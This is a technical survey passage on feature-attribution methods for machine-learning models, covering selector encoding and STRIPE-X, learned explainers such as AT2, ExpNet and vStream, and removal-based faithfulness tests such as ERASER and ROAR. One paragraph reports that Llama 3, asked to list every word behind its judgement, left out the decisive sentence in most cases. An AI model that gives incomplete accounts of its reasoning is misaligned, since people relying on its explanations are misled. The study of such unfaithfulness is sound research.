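The exact EVAL-X figures for images warrant some caution. The evaluator's training keeps each of 784 pixels with probability one half, which leaves about 392 and almost never fewer than 330, so an image with one visible pixel is unlike anything in its training data. This hardly affects the conclusion about L2X, because one pixel can't identify a digit, but the middling scores of INVASE and BASE-X are less certain.

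Jethani and colleagues also tested the troponin problem on artificial data with 11 features, including a control feature that determined which of the others mattered. REAL-X selected the control feature for every input, while the other methods selected it for between 24 and 62 per cent of inputs. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features. On one dataset, they made up 10.7 per cent of its selections, compared with 1.3 per cent for INVASE. On that dataset, accuracy under EVAL-X was 68.6 per cent for REAL-X and 68.4 per cent for L2X, although L2X selected the control feature for only 24 per cent of inputs. Leaving the control feature out of an explanation therefore barely affects a score based only on predictions.

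For a jointly trained model, a high EVAL-X score also shows only that the selected values are enough to predict the label. The model's own predictor may still be using the positions of those values.

### A definition of encoding

Before Puli and colleagues, researchers recognised encoding by example. Their definition compares two situations. In one, we know that the features in a set $v$ have the values $a$. In the other, we also know that the selector chose exactly those features. The selection encodes if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability, this extra knowledge changes the probability of the label:

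$$P(y\mid x_v=a,\;S=v)\neq P(y\mid x_v=a)$$

If the two sides are always equal, everything the explanation reveals about the label is in the visible values. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get".

They illustrate the definition with three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each showing 0 or 1. If $c=1$, the label matches $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c=0$, it matches $b$ with probability 0.9. Coin $c$ is a switch, like troponin. Suppose a selector shows $a$ when $c=1$ and $b$ when $c=0$, but never shows $c$. If we see $a=1$ and know nothing about the selector, the label has a 0.7 probability of being 1, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. If we know the selector's rule, we can infer from its choice of $a$ that $c=1$. This raises the probability to 0.9, so the selection encodes.

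Puli and colleagues proved that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. The guarantee fails once someone limits the number of features, as people usually do to keep explanations readable. They therefore proposed STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I(E_v;y\mid x_v=a)\bigr]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the penalty, not an attention weight, and $E_v$ is 1 if the selector chose $v$ and 0 otherwise. The mutual information is zero exactly when the selection doesn't encode. For the three coins, the average log-probabilities and the penalty work out as follows, with $\alpha=20$ as in the paper's experiments:

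| What the explanation shows | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| The switch and the coin it points to | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the coin the switch points to (encodes) | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always coin $a$ | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always the switch | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Among explanations limited to one coin, EVAL-X scores the encoding one highest. A selector trained on the same objective should therefore learn to encode, and Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X does. They gave it images made of four patches, in which a colour patch determined whether the label came from the upper or the lower animal picture. When allowed to select only one patch, REAL-X selected the relevant animal and left out the colour for every image in the dataset. Training on random subsets removes codes based purely on position, but it doesn't make a selector include a switch, such as the colour patch, when the selection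 limit leaves no room for it.

With a large enough penalty, STRIPE-X ranks every selection that doesn't encode above every selection that does. In the coin example, it ranks an explanation that always shows the switch, which predicts nothing by itself, above one that shows the right coin. A good STRIPE-X score therefore rules out encoding but doesn't show that the explanation is useful. The score also relies on estimated models, and Puli and colleagues warn that poor estimates can cause mistakes in either direction.

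Encoding can occur without a specially trained selector. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge film reviews and list every word that had affected its judgement. The reviews had the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", and some ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. For more than 70 per cent of the reviews, the model listed the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied to the film. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the −0.69 that marks encoding on this task.

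### Recent selectors and the claim of interpretability by construction

Later work on selectors has used pre-trained language models, whose capacity makes meaningless patterns easier to exploit. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* gives an example in which the selector picked only a full stop from a beer review labelled positive for appearance. If the selector happens to pick full stops more often from positive reviews, the predictor can learn that a full stop means a positive label, which in turn rewards the selector for picking more of them. This can happen even if the dataset contains no link between full stops and ratings.

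Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep 10 per cent of each review without regard to the label, then trained a predictor on the fragments. It reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58 per cent accurate on the same fragments, so they seemed to contain little sentiment. However, the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training fragments. The 58 per cent figure may also understate how much sentiment the fragments contain, since they are unfamiliar inputs for a model trained on full reviews. The experiment shows that a predictor readily fits accidental patterns, but it is weaker evidence that joint training then builds a code from those patterns.

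Liu and colleagues' remedy adds an attacker, a second selector trained to pick words from each text that make the predictor give a wrong answer. The predictor is then trained to give every class equal probability on those words. If it has learned that full stops mean "positive", the attacker can pick full stops from negative reviews, and the extra training weakens that association. They report better results than recent rationale methods on six text and two graph datasets.

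*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists several older remedies for meaningless selections. One adds a predictor that reads only the unselected text, and another reduces the information that the selected and unselected parts share. The paper still treats the problem as open for pre-trained models, and traces it to the predictor's use of the selected text alone. That restriction also guarantees that the prediction is based only on the selected text.

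These models are interpretable by construction only in the sense that we know which values the predictor can access. Claiming that the selected features explain why the whole model reached its decision requires either a test for encoding or a stricter design. The simplest such design selects the same features for every input. A fixed selection can't depend on the input, so it can't encode information about it, and a column the designer drops from the whole table plays no part in any prediction.

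Designs that adapt to each input can have the same property if they also show everything that affects the selection. A decision tree, for example, reads one feature, uses its value to choose the next, and can report the whole path. For the three coins, a selector built this way would have to show the switch before picking a coin. Its explanation would need two features, while the encoding selector shows only one, so a strict limit on length can rule out the explanation that shows the switch.

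## Networks trained to predict importance scores

A trained explainer learns from many examples to output a score for each feature. Unlike a selector, it does not change or become part of the model it is supposed to explain. Its main advantage is speed. Measuring the effect of removing features requires running the model many times for every new text, while an explainer needs those runs only during training.

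The training target determines what the score means. For example, two recent methods both feed the attention weights of individual heads into a very small function, but one trains the function to predict how removing text changes the model's output, and the other trains it to predict which words people would mark as evidence.

### Predicting the effect of removal

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, set out to measure how much each part of a prompt influenced the text that a language model generated from it. They call these parts sources, and a source can be a token or a whole sentence. A vector $v$ of ones and zeros records which sources stay in the prompt $X$, and $f(v)$ is the probability that the model generates the same text $Y$ from what is left. A common way to get scores from $f$ is to approximate it with a surrogate, a simpler function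 that adds up one number per source:

$$\hat f(v)=\sum_i w_i\,v_i$$

The number $w_i$ then serves as the importance score of source $i$. Fitting these numbers separately for each text takes dozens of model runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2, calculates them from attention weights instead:

$$w_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

Here $a_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the total attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the tokens of source $i$, averaged over the tokens of $Y$. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ sets how much to rely on that head, and it is the same for every text.

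To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 prompts with the model's responses and ran the model 32 more times on each. In every run, they dropped each source with probability one half by blocking attention to it in all layers and heads, then recorded the probability of the original response. They converted the recorded probabilities to logits and adjusted $\theta$ to maximize the correlation between the surrogate's totals and those logits. All heads start with the same coefficient, so before training AT2 is an average of attention weights.

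Because correlation ignores scale, the scores can only be used to compare sources within one text. A score of 0.3 doesn't correspond to any particular fall in probability, and a source that scores 0.3 in one text may not have mattered more than a source that scores 0.2 in another.

AT2 also depends on finding attention heads whose weights track each token's influence on the output. The three-token model has only one head, so AT2 learns a single coefficient. If we drop tokens at random, count the logit of an empty text as zero and fit the logit as a sum of the remaining tokens' scores, the best scores are −0.71, 1.64 and −0.47. AT2 can only multiply the attention weights, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, by its coefficient. The best coefficient is negative, so token 3 ranks first even though it lowers the logit. The resulting predictions have a correlation of just 0.14 with the logit.

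A large language model has far more heads to choose from. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 1,024. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a question about the shortest field goal in an American football match to show how much heads differ. One head in layer 19 of the language model Phi-3.5-mini put its weight on "27", "21" and "25", the three distances in the answer, while two other heads put theirs on apparently unrelated parts of the match report.

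### Measuring how good the predictions are

Cohen-Wang and colleagues grade scores in two ways. The top-$k$ drop removes the $k$ highest-scoring sources and measures the fall in log-probability:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop}=\log p(Y\mid X)-\log p(Y\mid X\setminus\text{top }k)$$

This is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale. A drop of 1 means that the response has become about 2.7 times less likely.

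The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. It makes many random removals $v^{(1)},\dots,v^{(m)}$ and calculates the rank correlation $\rho$ between the actual probabilities and the totals that the scores predict:

$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Bigl(\bigl\{f(v^{(j)})\bigr\}_j,\;\bigl\{\textstyle\sum_i w_i v^{(j)}_i\bigr\}_j\Bigr)$$

The LDS shouldn't be judged against 0 and 1, because scores that don't distinguish between sources can exceed 0 and the best possible scores can fall short of 1. If one of ten sources has all the influence, giving all ten the same positive score still predicts that the response becomes less likely as more text is removed, which produces a correlation of about 0.3. Now suppose that the response is equally likely whenever at least one of two sentences is present, and less likely when both are removed. No pair of scores can reproduce this pattern, and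 the highest possible LDS over the four versions of the prompt is 0.82. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list such interactions among the effects that AT2 can't capture.

### Results for prompts and for written thoughts

In context attribution, the sources are parts of a document that the user supplies with a question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples each from a news summary dataset and three question-answering datasets. On both measures, AT2 did better than gradients and a plain average of attention weights, and about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each text with many removals. The plain average was quite poor for Phi-3.5-mini, so most of AT2's benefit on that model came from learning how to weight the heads. Both measures use the kind of removal whose effects AT2 was trained to predict, which gives it an advantage over gradients.

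Some language models write out intermediate thoughts before they respond. Thought attribution scores how much each sentence or token of those thoughts influences the final response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, using reading questions that require some calculation and opinion questions about global issues. AT2 again beat gradients and average attention.

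One of the paper's randomly chosen examples shows roughly how precise the scores are. The model had written a series of thoughts about whether a government favoured democracy in its region. A surrogate fitted with 256 removals gave two sentences a score of at least a fifth of the maximum. AT2 scored those two and three others above that threshold, and average attention scored eight above it.

When AT2's training blocks one thought, it leaves the text of the others unchanged, so a high score reflects only the thought's direct effect on the response. If an early thought led the model to write a later one that the response repeats, blocking the early thought leaves the later one in place. The response stays likely and the early thought gets a low score, even though the model might never have reached that conclusion without it. Sentences that sum up the reasoning therefore tend to score higher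 than the steps that led to them.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out another limit, which also applies to prompts. Attention helps produce the whole distribution over possible next words. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its attention heads probably attend to evidence for both, so AT2 may credit evidence for "dog" when the model writes "cat".

### What the speed buys

Scoring a new text with AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute attention weights it didn't store. Surrogates fitted to each text need at least 32 forward passes per text for similar quality. Training AT2 takes about 64,000 passes, so it uses less total compute than the surrogates after roughly 2,000 texts. Its coefficients are specific to one language model, so a developer who replaces the model has to train them again.

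Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2's speed to improve answers on HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question comes with several passages, only two of them relevant. The model first answered with all the passages. AT2 scored each passage by its influence on the answer, and the model then answered again with only the top-scored passages. Over 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than pruning by average attention or by a surrogate fitted with 32 removals.

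The experiment shows that the scores are useful, but it is weaker evidence that they are faithful. A search tool that picked passages relevant to the question would also improve the answers, without any information about the model. AT2 outperformed the kind of surrogate it is meant to imitate. This is possible because 32 removals give a noisy estimate for a single text, whereas AT2 learned its coefficients from many HotpotQA questions.

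### Predicting what people would mark

ExpNet, which Mihaila (2026) introduced in *Learning to Explain*, also turns the weights of individual heads into a score for each word. It works with BERT classifiers. BERT places a special classification token in front of the text, and the classifier makes its prediction from that token's vector in the last layer. For every other token $j$, ExpNet takes 24 attention weights from the last layer's 12 heads: 12 from the classification token to token $j$, and 12 in the opposite direction. These form the feature vector $f_j$, which passes through 16 hidden units:

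$$h_j=\max(0,\,W_1f_j+b_1),\qquad \hat y_j=\sigma(w_2\cdot h_j+b_2)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. ExpNet has only 417 parameters, and BERT's own weights don't change.

The training target is a list of the words that an annotator marked as justifying the correct label, so $\hat y_j$ estimates the probability that an annotator would mark token $j$. Human annotators marked the words in HateXplain, a collection of hateful and offensive posts. Mihaila used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to mark the training texts of SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and CoLA (sentences with grammatical errors). Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of these tasks at a time, using only texts that BERT had classified correctly, and tested it on the third. The F1 scores measure how closely the words that each method marked match the annotators' choices.

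| F1 on the held-out task | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best existing method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Average attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| ExpNet, only attention from the classification token | 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.484 |
| ExpNet, only attention to the classification token | 0.269 | 0.384 | 0.503 |

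The best existing method on SST-2 was a form of relevance propagation. On the other two tasks it was Grad-CAM, which scores tokens by their last-layer vectors and those vectors' gradients.

ExpNet has the highest F1 on all three tasks, though the comparison exaggerates its lead. Mihaila reports the gain on CoLA as 31 per cent in the results, which matches the F1 scores, and as 24.8 per cent in the conclusion. The baseline for that gain is close to meaningless, because each existing method had to mark its 15 top-scored words, which is almost the whole of a typical CoLA sentence. These methods therefore found between 88 and 100 per cent of the right words, but about four in five of the words they marked were wrong. Marking every word would give an F1 of about 0.355. Random marking should not exceed that on average, so its reported score of 0.387 is probably luck or an error.

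ExpNet sets its own cut-off and can mark a different number of words in each text. On SST-2 it marked about 2.3 times as many words as the annotators did. Mihaila also compared the methods by how well they ranked the words annotators had marked above the other words, which doesn't depend on a cut-off. By that measure, ExpNet was best only on SST-2, and some gradient-based methods were slightly better on CoLA and HateXplain.

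Mihaila describes the test annotations for SST-2 and CoLA in one place as the independent work of two people and in another as their verification of marks made by the language model. If the second description is right, the test partly measures agreement with that model.

### Why agreement with people is a different claim

Half of ExpNet's features cannot have affected BERT's prediction. These are the 12 weights for the attention that token $j$ gives to the classification token in the last layer. They change only the vector at position $j$, which the classifier does not use. Yet on HateXplain, a version of ExpNet that used only these weights matched the annotators best of all, with an F1 of 0.503. The weights may still correlate with what BERT used, since BERT computes them from the hidden states that also feed the prediction, but neither the training nor the test measures whether they do.

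A high ExpNet score therefore means that people would probably mark the word, so the score measures plausibility. Mihaila defends this choice by criticising tests of faithfulness. Deleting words produces texts unlike any the model saw in training, and a model with redundant pathways can keep its prediction after losing something it was using. Mihaila also argues that validation by deletion is circular because nobody knows the true importance of each word. Mihaila concludes that agreement with human reasons is a more principled standard for high-stakes uses.

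The objection about unnatural texts is fair, and it also applies to AT2's training. Redundancy is less of a problem for methods, such as Shapley values, that average over many different removals. The lack of known answers is a difficulty that human annotations don't solve, because they are evidence about the annotators rather than about BERT.

Suppose a BERT classifier has learned that a certain reviewer always dislikes films, so it rates a review as negative mainly because of the reviewer's name. Removing the name changes the prediction, so an explainer with AT2's target should learn to give the name a high score. Annotators would mark words such as "dull" and "predictable" and ignore the name. An explainer trained on their marks would learn to discount any head that attends to names, so its heatmap would make the faulty classifier look sensible.

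This target is therefore most dangerous in high-stakes uses. Mihaila cites Jacovi and Goldberg for the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations, but they used the example of the judge to warn against relying on plausibility. Mihaila also trained and tested ExpNet only on correct predictions, although the people who most need an explanation often want to know why a model got something wrong. In the limitations section, Mihaila comes close to conceding the point by recommending that the output be described as "explanations aligned with annotator reasoning patterns". ExpNet can be useful under that description, for example to a moderator who wants to find the offensive words in a long post quickly.

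### Explainers that output Shapley values

Shapley values give a trained explainer a precisely defined target. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) divides an image into 196 patches, which have about $10^{59}$ subsets, far too many to compute the values exactly.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2022), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network that estimates all the Shapley values of an input in one forward pass, without needing correct values to learn from. Their method builds on the fact that Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem:

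$$\min_\phi\sum_{S}\mu(S)\Bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The sum runs over all subsets except the empty and full ones, and the scores must add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. Each training step can therefore draw a random input and a random subset, run the model on that subset, and correct the explainer's scores if their sum differs from the model's output. Over many inputs, this moves the scores towards the Shapley values, which never have to be calculated. Training also doesn't reward encoding, because no predictor takes the explainer's choices as input.

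This target is similar to AT2's. Both come from fitting a sum to the model's output on partial inputs, but AT2's coin flips make every subset equally likely, while $\mu$ gives more weight to very small and very large ones. With ten features, a subset of one gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five. In the three-token model, equal weighting gave −0.71, 1.64 and −0.47, and the Shapley values are −0.66, 1.70 and −0.42. Both rank the tokens in the same order, but only the Shapley values add up to the logit of 0.62.

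Another approach calculates good estimates of the importance scores for a set of training texts, then trains a network to predict them. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a version for text classification in which BERT produces a vector for each word and a linear layer turns each vector into a score. Training minimises the squared error between these scores and estimates from a slower sampling method. If the estimates are noisy but right on average, the noise tends to cancel out over many texts. If they are systematically wrong, the network learns the error, and its test error can still be low because it is measured against the same kind of estimate.

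In *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025) combined the explainer and the model in one network, ViaSHAP, which outputs a score for each feature and then adds the scores to get its prediction. They report significantly more accurate explanations than FastSHAP's on tabular and image data, and one version predicted about as well as leading methods for tabular data. The scores always sum to the prediction, but that doesn't make them Shapley values, because a logit of 0.62 can be divided among three features in many ways, including 0.62, 0 and 0. The accuracy of the division still depends on how well training has matched the scores to the model's output on partial inputs. ViaSHAP also can't explain a model that someone else has already trained.

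### Scores for images while a model reasons

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies almost the same method as AT2 to models that write out their reasoning about an image. Its system, vStream, divides the image into 16 to 128 regions, using features from a separate vision model to keep objects and blocks of text together. For each step of the reasoning, it scores every region with a weighted sum of attention weights, with one learned coefficient per head. The training target is the fall in the log-probability of the written step when the model can't attend to certain regions. As with AT2, training used 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each. It took about four and a half hours on one GPU.

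These are the averages over five kinds of task for one of the four models they tested, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradient of the input | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM (token activation maps) | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
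| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Random scores reach an LDS of 0.31, presumably for the same reason as the equal scores in the example with ten sources. Average attention does only slightly better than random scores, while vStream is about as accurate as the best slow methods and takes roughly a hundredth of the time.

In a comparison of actual and predicted effects for the same model, vStream's scores explained 65 per cent of the variance. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network with 256 times as many parameters raised this only to 67 per cent. Attention weights therefore seem to lack some of the information needed to predict these effects, although random variation may account for part of the unexplained variance.

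### Unfamiliar inputs

A trained explainer applies what it learned from other inputs, so its scores can be wrong for inputs that its training set didn't cover. Methods that remove features from an input measure the effect on the model's output directly, even when the input is unusual.

In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, AT2 coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for sentences. But apart from the opinion questions, the tests covered fairly similar uses, in which a model answers from a text or reasons through a problem.

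vStream transferred less well between kinds of image. Trained and tested on mathematical diagrams, it had an LDS of 0.72. Trained on documents and tested on the diagrams, it had 0.53. Kang and colleagues describe transfer as retaining 75 to 90 per cent of performance for most pairs of tasks, but this ignores the floor. Random scores had 0.31 on the diagrams, so the version trained on documents kept just over half of the advantage over chance. Training on a mixture of all five tasks removed the problem for those tasks.

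vStream did well on medical scans without retraining, although Kang and colleagues say it was trained only on natural images. Its LDS on the scans was 0.67, compared with 0.66 for AttnLRP. The best score for transfer between tasks with Qwen3-VL was lower, at 0.65. vStream takes only attention weights as input, and Kang and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on whether the new attention patterns resemble those in training. A user can't judge this by looking at the image.

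The model's mistakes are also unfamiliar input, because vStream, like ExpNet, learned only from examples that the model had answered correctly. Kang and colleagues found that vStream's accuracy stayed stable throughout reasoning chains that ended in a correct answer, but dropped about a fifth of the way through chains that ended in a wrong one. The explainer thus becomes less reliable when the model is reasoning toward a wrong answer, which is when a user would most want to consult it.

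### Detecting an explainer's errors

Kang and colleagues propose using this fall in accuracy as an early warning that the reasoning is failing. However, calculating the accuracy requires measuring the actual effects of removal, which vStream is designed to avoid.

The appearance of the heatmap isn't a reliable sign of error either. In Kang and colleagues' test of invented objects, scores were more concentrated when the model described something that wasn't in the image than when it was correct (0.228 compared with 0.209). Yet they write in an appendix that scores often become diffuse when the model makes this error, and suggest using this to detect it.

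The most direct way to check an explainer that predicts the effect of removal is to remove something. A user who doubts an AT2 score can block the sentence and see whether the response becomes less likely, which takes one more run. Thirty-two random removals are enough for a rough LDS for that text. Doing this for every text would use up the computation the explainer saves, but checking a random sample would show how often it fails in a particular use.

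Checking the total of a set of Shapley estimates takes even less computation. If the estimates don't add up to the difference between the model's output on the full input and its output on an empty input, at least one is wrong. This check catches only some errors, and none in a system such as ViaSHAP, where the scores add up by design.

*Selective Explanations* (2024) describes a method that predicts which inputs a trained explainer will explain badly. The method then runs the model on partial versions of only those inputs and combines the results with the explainer's first guess. In experiments on language models and classifiers for tabular data, this improved the worst explanations. The prediction of which inputs need this treatment may also fail on kinds of input that nobody has tried.

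A guarantee would require a mathematical proof rather than a second prediction. *Verified SHAP* (2026) aims to prove bounds on the exact Shapley values of a neural network. The bounds assume that a missing feature is replaced with values drawn from other data. If an explainer was trained with this definition, any score outside the bounds is certainly wrong, but a score from an explainer trained with another definition could fall outside them and still be accurate for its own target.

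None of these checks can expose an error in ExpNet's scores. Running BERT again shows what BERT depends on, which ExpNet was not trained to predict. Only more annotators could show that one of its scores is wrong.

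## Testing scores by removing features

Removing one sentence and rerunning the model can expose a single wrong score. Researchers use the same test on a larger scale to decide which scoring method is most faithful. Choices in how the test is set up can reverse the ranking of the methods.

### The usual procedure

The tester takes a trained model and new texts, scores every word with each method, and ranks the words by score. The tester then removes either the top-ranked words (for comprehensiveness) or all the others (for sufficiency), reruns the model, and measures the fall in probability. This fall is averaged over several amounts of removal and over all texts. The tester repeats these steps with random scores for comparison, because removing words at random usually lowers the probability too.

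Later studies, including Cunningham and Muça Cirone's, took their measures from ERASER, which DeYoung and colleagues assembled from seven existing datasets. They released it with results for three scoring methods and a random control. Each cell below gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better).

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
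| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Film reviews | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC (reading questions) | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
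| CoS-E (common sense) | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI (language inference) | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

Attention's sufficiency values need to be compared with those for random scores, shown in the last column. Attention does no better than random in four of the seven datasets, including FEVER, where both get 0.122. The classifiers for the first two datasets were weak, with F1 scores of 0.429 and 0.471, and removing words from a text reveals little about a model that makes poor use of them.

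Gradients score better than attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, while attention scores better on sufficiency in five. A study that reported only one measure could therefore support either method, depending on the measure. DeYoung and colleagues decline to favour any one metric and call their table of results a "results board" rather than a leaderboard. They did not apply these tests to selectors because they considered them faithful by construction, an exemption that later findings on encoding make hard to defend.

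### What takes the place of a removed word

In the three-token model, attention ranks token 1 first, and weight times content ranks token 2 first. Suppose the test favours the method whose top token changes the logit more, in either direction, when removed. If we delete the token and renormalise the weights, the logit changes by 1.21 for token 1 and 0.60 for token 2, which favours attention. If we instead set the token's content to zero and keep the weights fixed, the changes are 0.07 and 0.60, which favours weight times content. Another common choice is to replace the content with an average value. If that average is 1, the changes are 0.63 and 0.40, which favours attention again.

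In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing words from the input to the transformers BERT and RoBERTa. They removed the same random words each way and measured the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they blocked attention to the words or replaced them with the mask token, the placeholder for hidden words in these models' pre-training. Deleting the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention, and replacing their vectors with zeros lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token. Since the same words were missing each time, their loss can't explain these differences.

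Averaging predictions over substitute words generated by a language model often gave the worst results, regularly more than 10 points below the best, although these texts should look the most natural. This is likely because the substitutes add evidence of their own. For example, a generator filling the gap in "a ___ film" may choose "dull". Accuracy is therefore an imperfect guide to how unfamiliar an input is.

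Mylonas and colleagues argue for replacing a removed word with the unknown-word marker instead. In one of their examples, when they deleted "is" from a sentence, the attention from "metric" to "amazing" rose from 0.07 to 0.12 because the two words were now closer together. When they replaced "is" with the marker, the attention rose only to 0.08. They reject the mask token because the model has learned to fill it with a word that suits the context. Hase and colleagues didn't test the unknown-word marker, so their results don't show which replacement is better.

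Testers must also decide whether to remove features from the input text or inside the model. Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted words from the text because they wanted scores for words. Cunningham and Muça Cirone zeroed value vectors inside the model, which can leave information about a word at other positions.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The best-known evidence that removing features can mislead comes from images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a randomly chosen 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar appearance of the images, not from missing information.

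Hooker and colleagues conclude that without retraining, nobody can tell whether a drop in accuracy means that the removed features were informative. Hase and colleagues find this argument incomplete. They reply that the cause is clear for a particular trained model, because replacing the features changed its prediction. They object instead to what determines the model's output on an input with replaced features.

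Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative and tests it by replacing the word with the mask token. The training data never included that token, so the output for it depends largely on the random starting values and the training settings. Every importance score calculated from that output depends on them too, although readers of a heatmap expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data.

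### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each scoring method, the tester scores the pixels in every training and test image and replaces the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent. The tester then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The better the ranking, the faster accuracy should fall as more pixels are replaced. The procedure takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, 2,700 networks in all, though some of the datasets were for a companion test that kept the top pixels.

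Under ROAR, three standard methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than random scores, although they had seemed to work when tested without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the scores of many noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

However, ROAR tests networks other than the one that produced the scores. As *GANMEX* (2020) observes, ROAR is more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ, but argue that a drop in accuracy very probably means that the original model found the removed features informative. They support ROAR with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features contain information about the label:

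$$x=\frac{a\,z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

Hooker and colleagues used synthetic data with 16 features, only four of which depend on a variable $z$. The label is the sign of $z$. All the features share one source of noise, and each also has its own. Hooker and colleagues then ranked the features deliberately badly, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Removing features in this order without retraining quickly reduced a linear model's accuracy, which they treat as a false sign that the removed features were informative. Under ROAR, which retrains the model after features are removed, accuracy held until 75 per cent of the features were gone.

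The formula suggests a different interpretation, that the model did depend on the 12 uninformative features. A linear model can use them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four, so a least-squares fit will generally give them non-zero coefficients. The test without retraining correctly detected this dependence, while ROAR correctly showed that the features were uninformative.

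ROAR also has a problem that resembles encoding. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Rong and colleagues that the pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal the class. If the removed pixels form the exact outline of a bird, the retrained network can learn to recognise that outline. Its accuracy then stays high, so a good ranking scores poorly on the test.

The shape of the removed area also matters because ROAR seems to favour blurry heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs. Blurring the heatmap of one method, InputIBA, raised its result to about the level of two methods with smoother heatmaps, even though blurring adds no information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and in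 a related test, ROAD. This may be because a network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but can't fill in a solid hole. The same effect could partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which, as Hooker and colleagues noticed, tended to remove whole objects.

### Training the model to handle gaps

Hase and colleagues prepare the model for the test by adding, during training, a second copy of each text with most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and raised accuracy on texts with gaps by up to 22.9 points. It also almost erased the differences between kinds of removal. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) describes a similar way of fine-tuning RoBERTa that did not reduce performance on any of 16 datasets.

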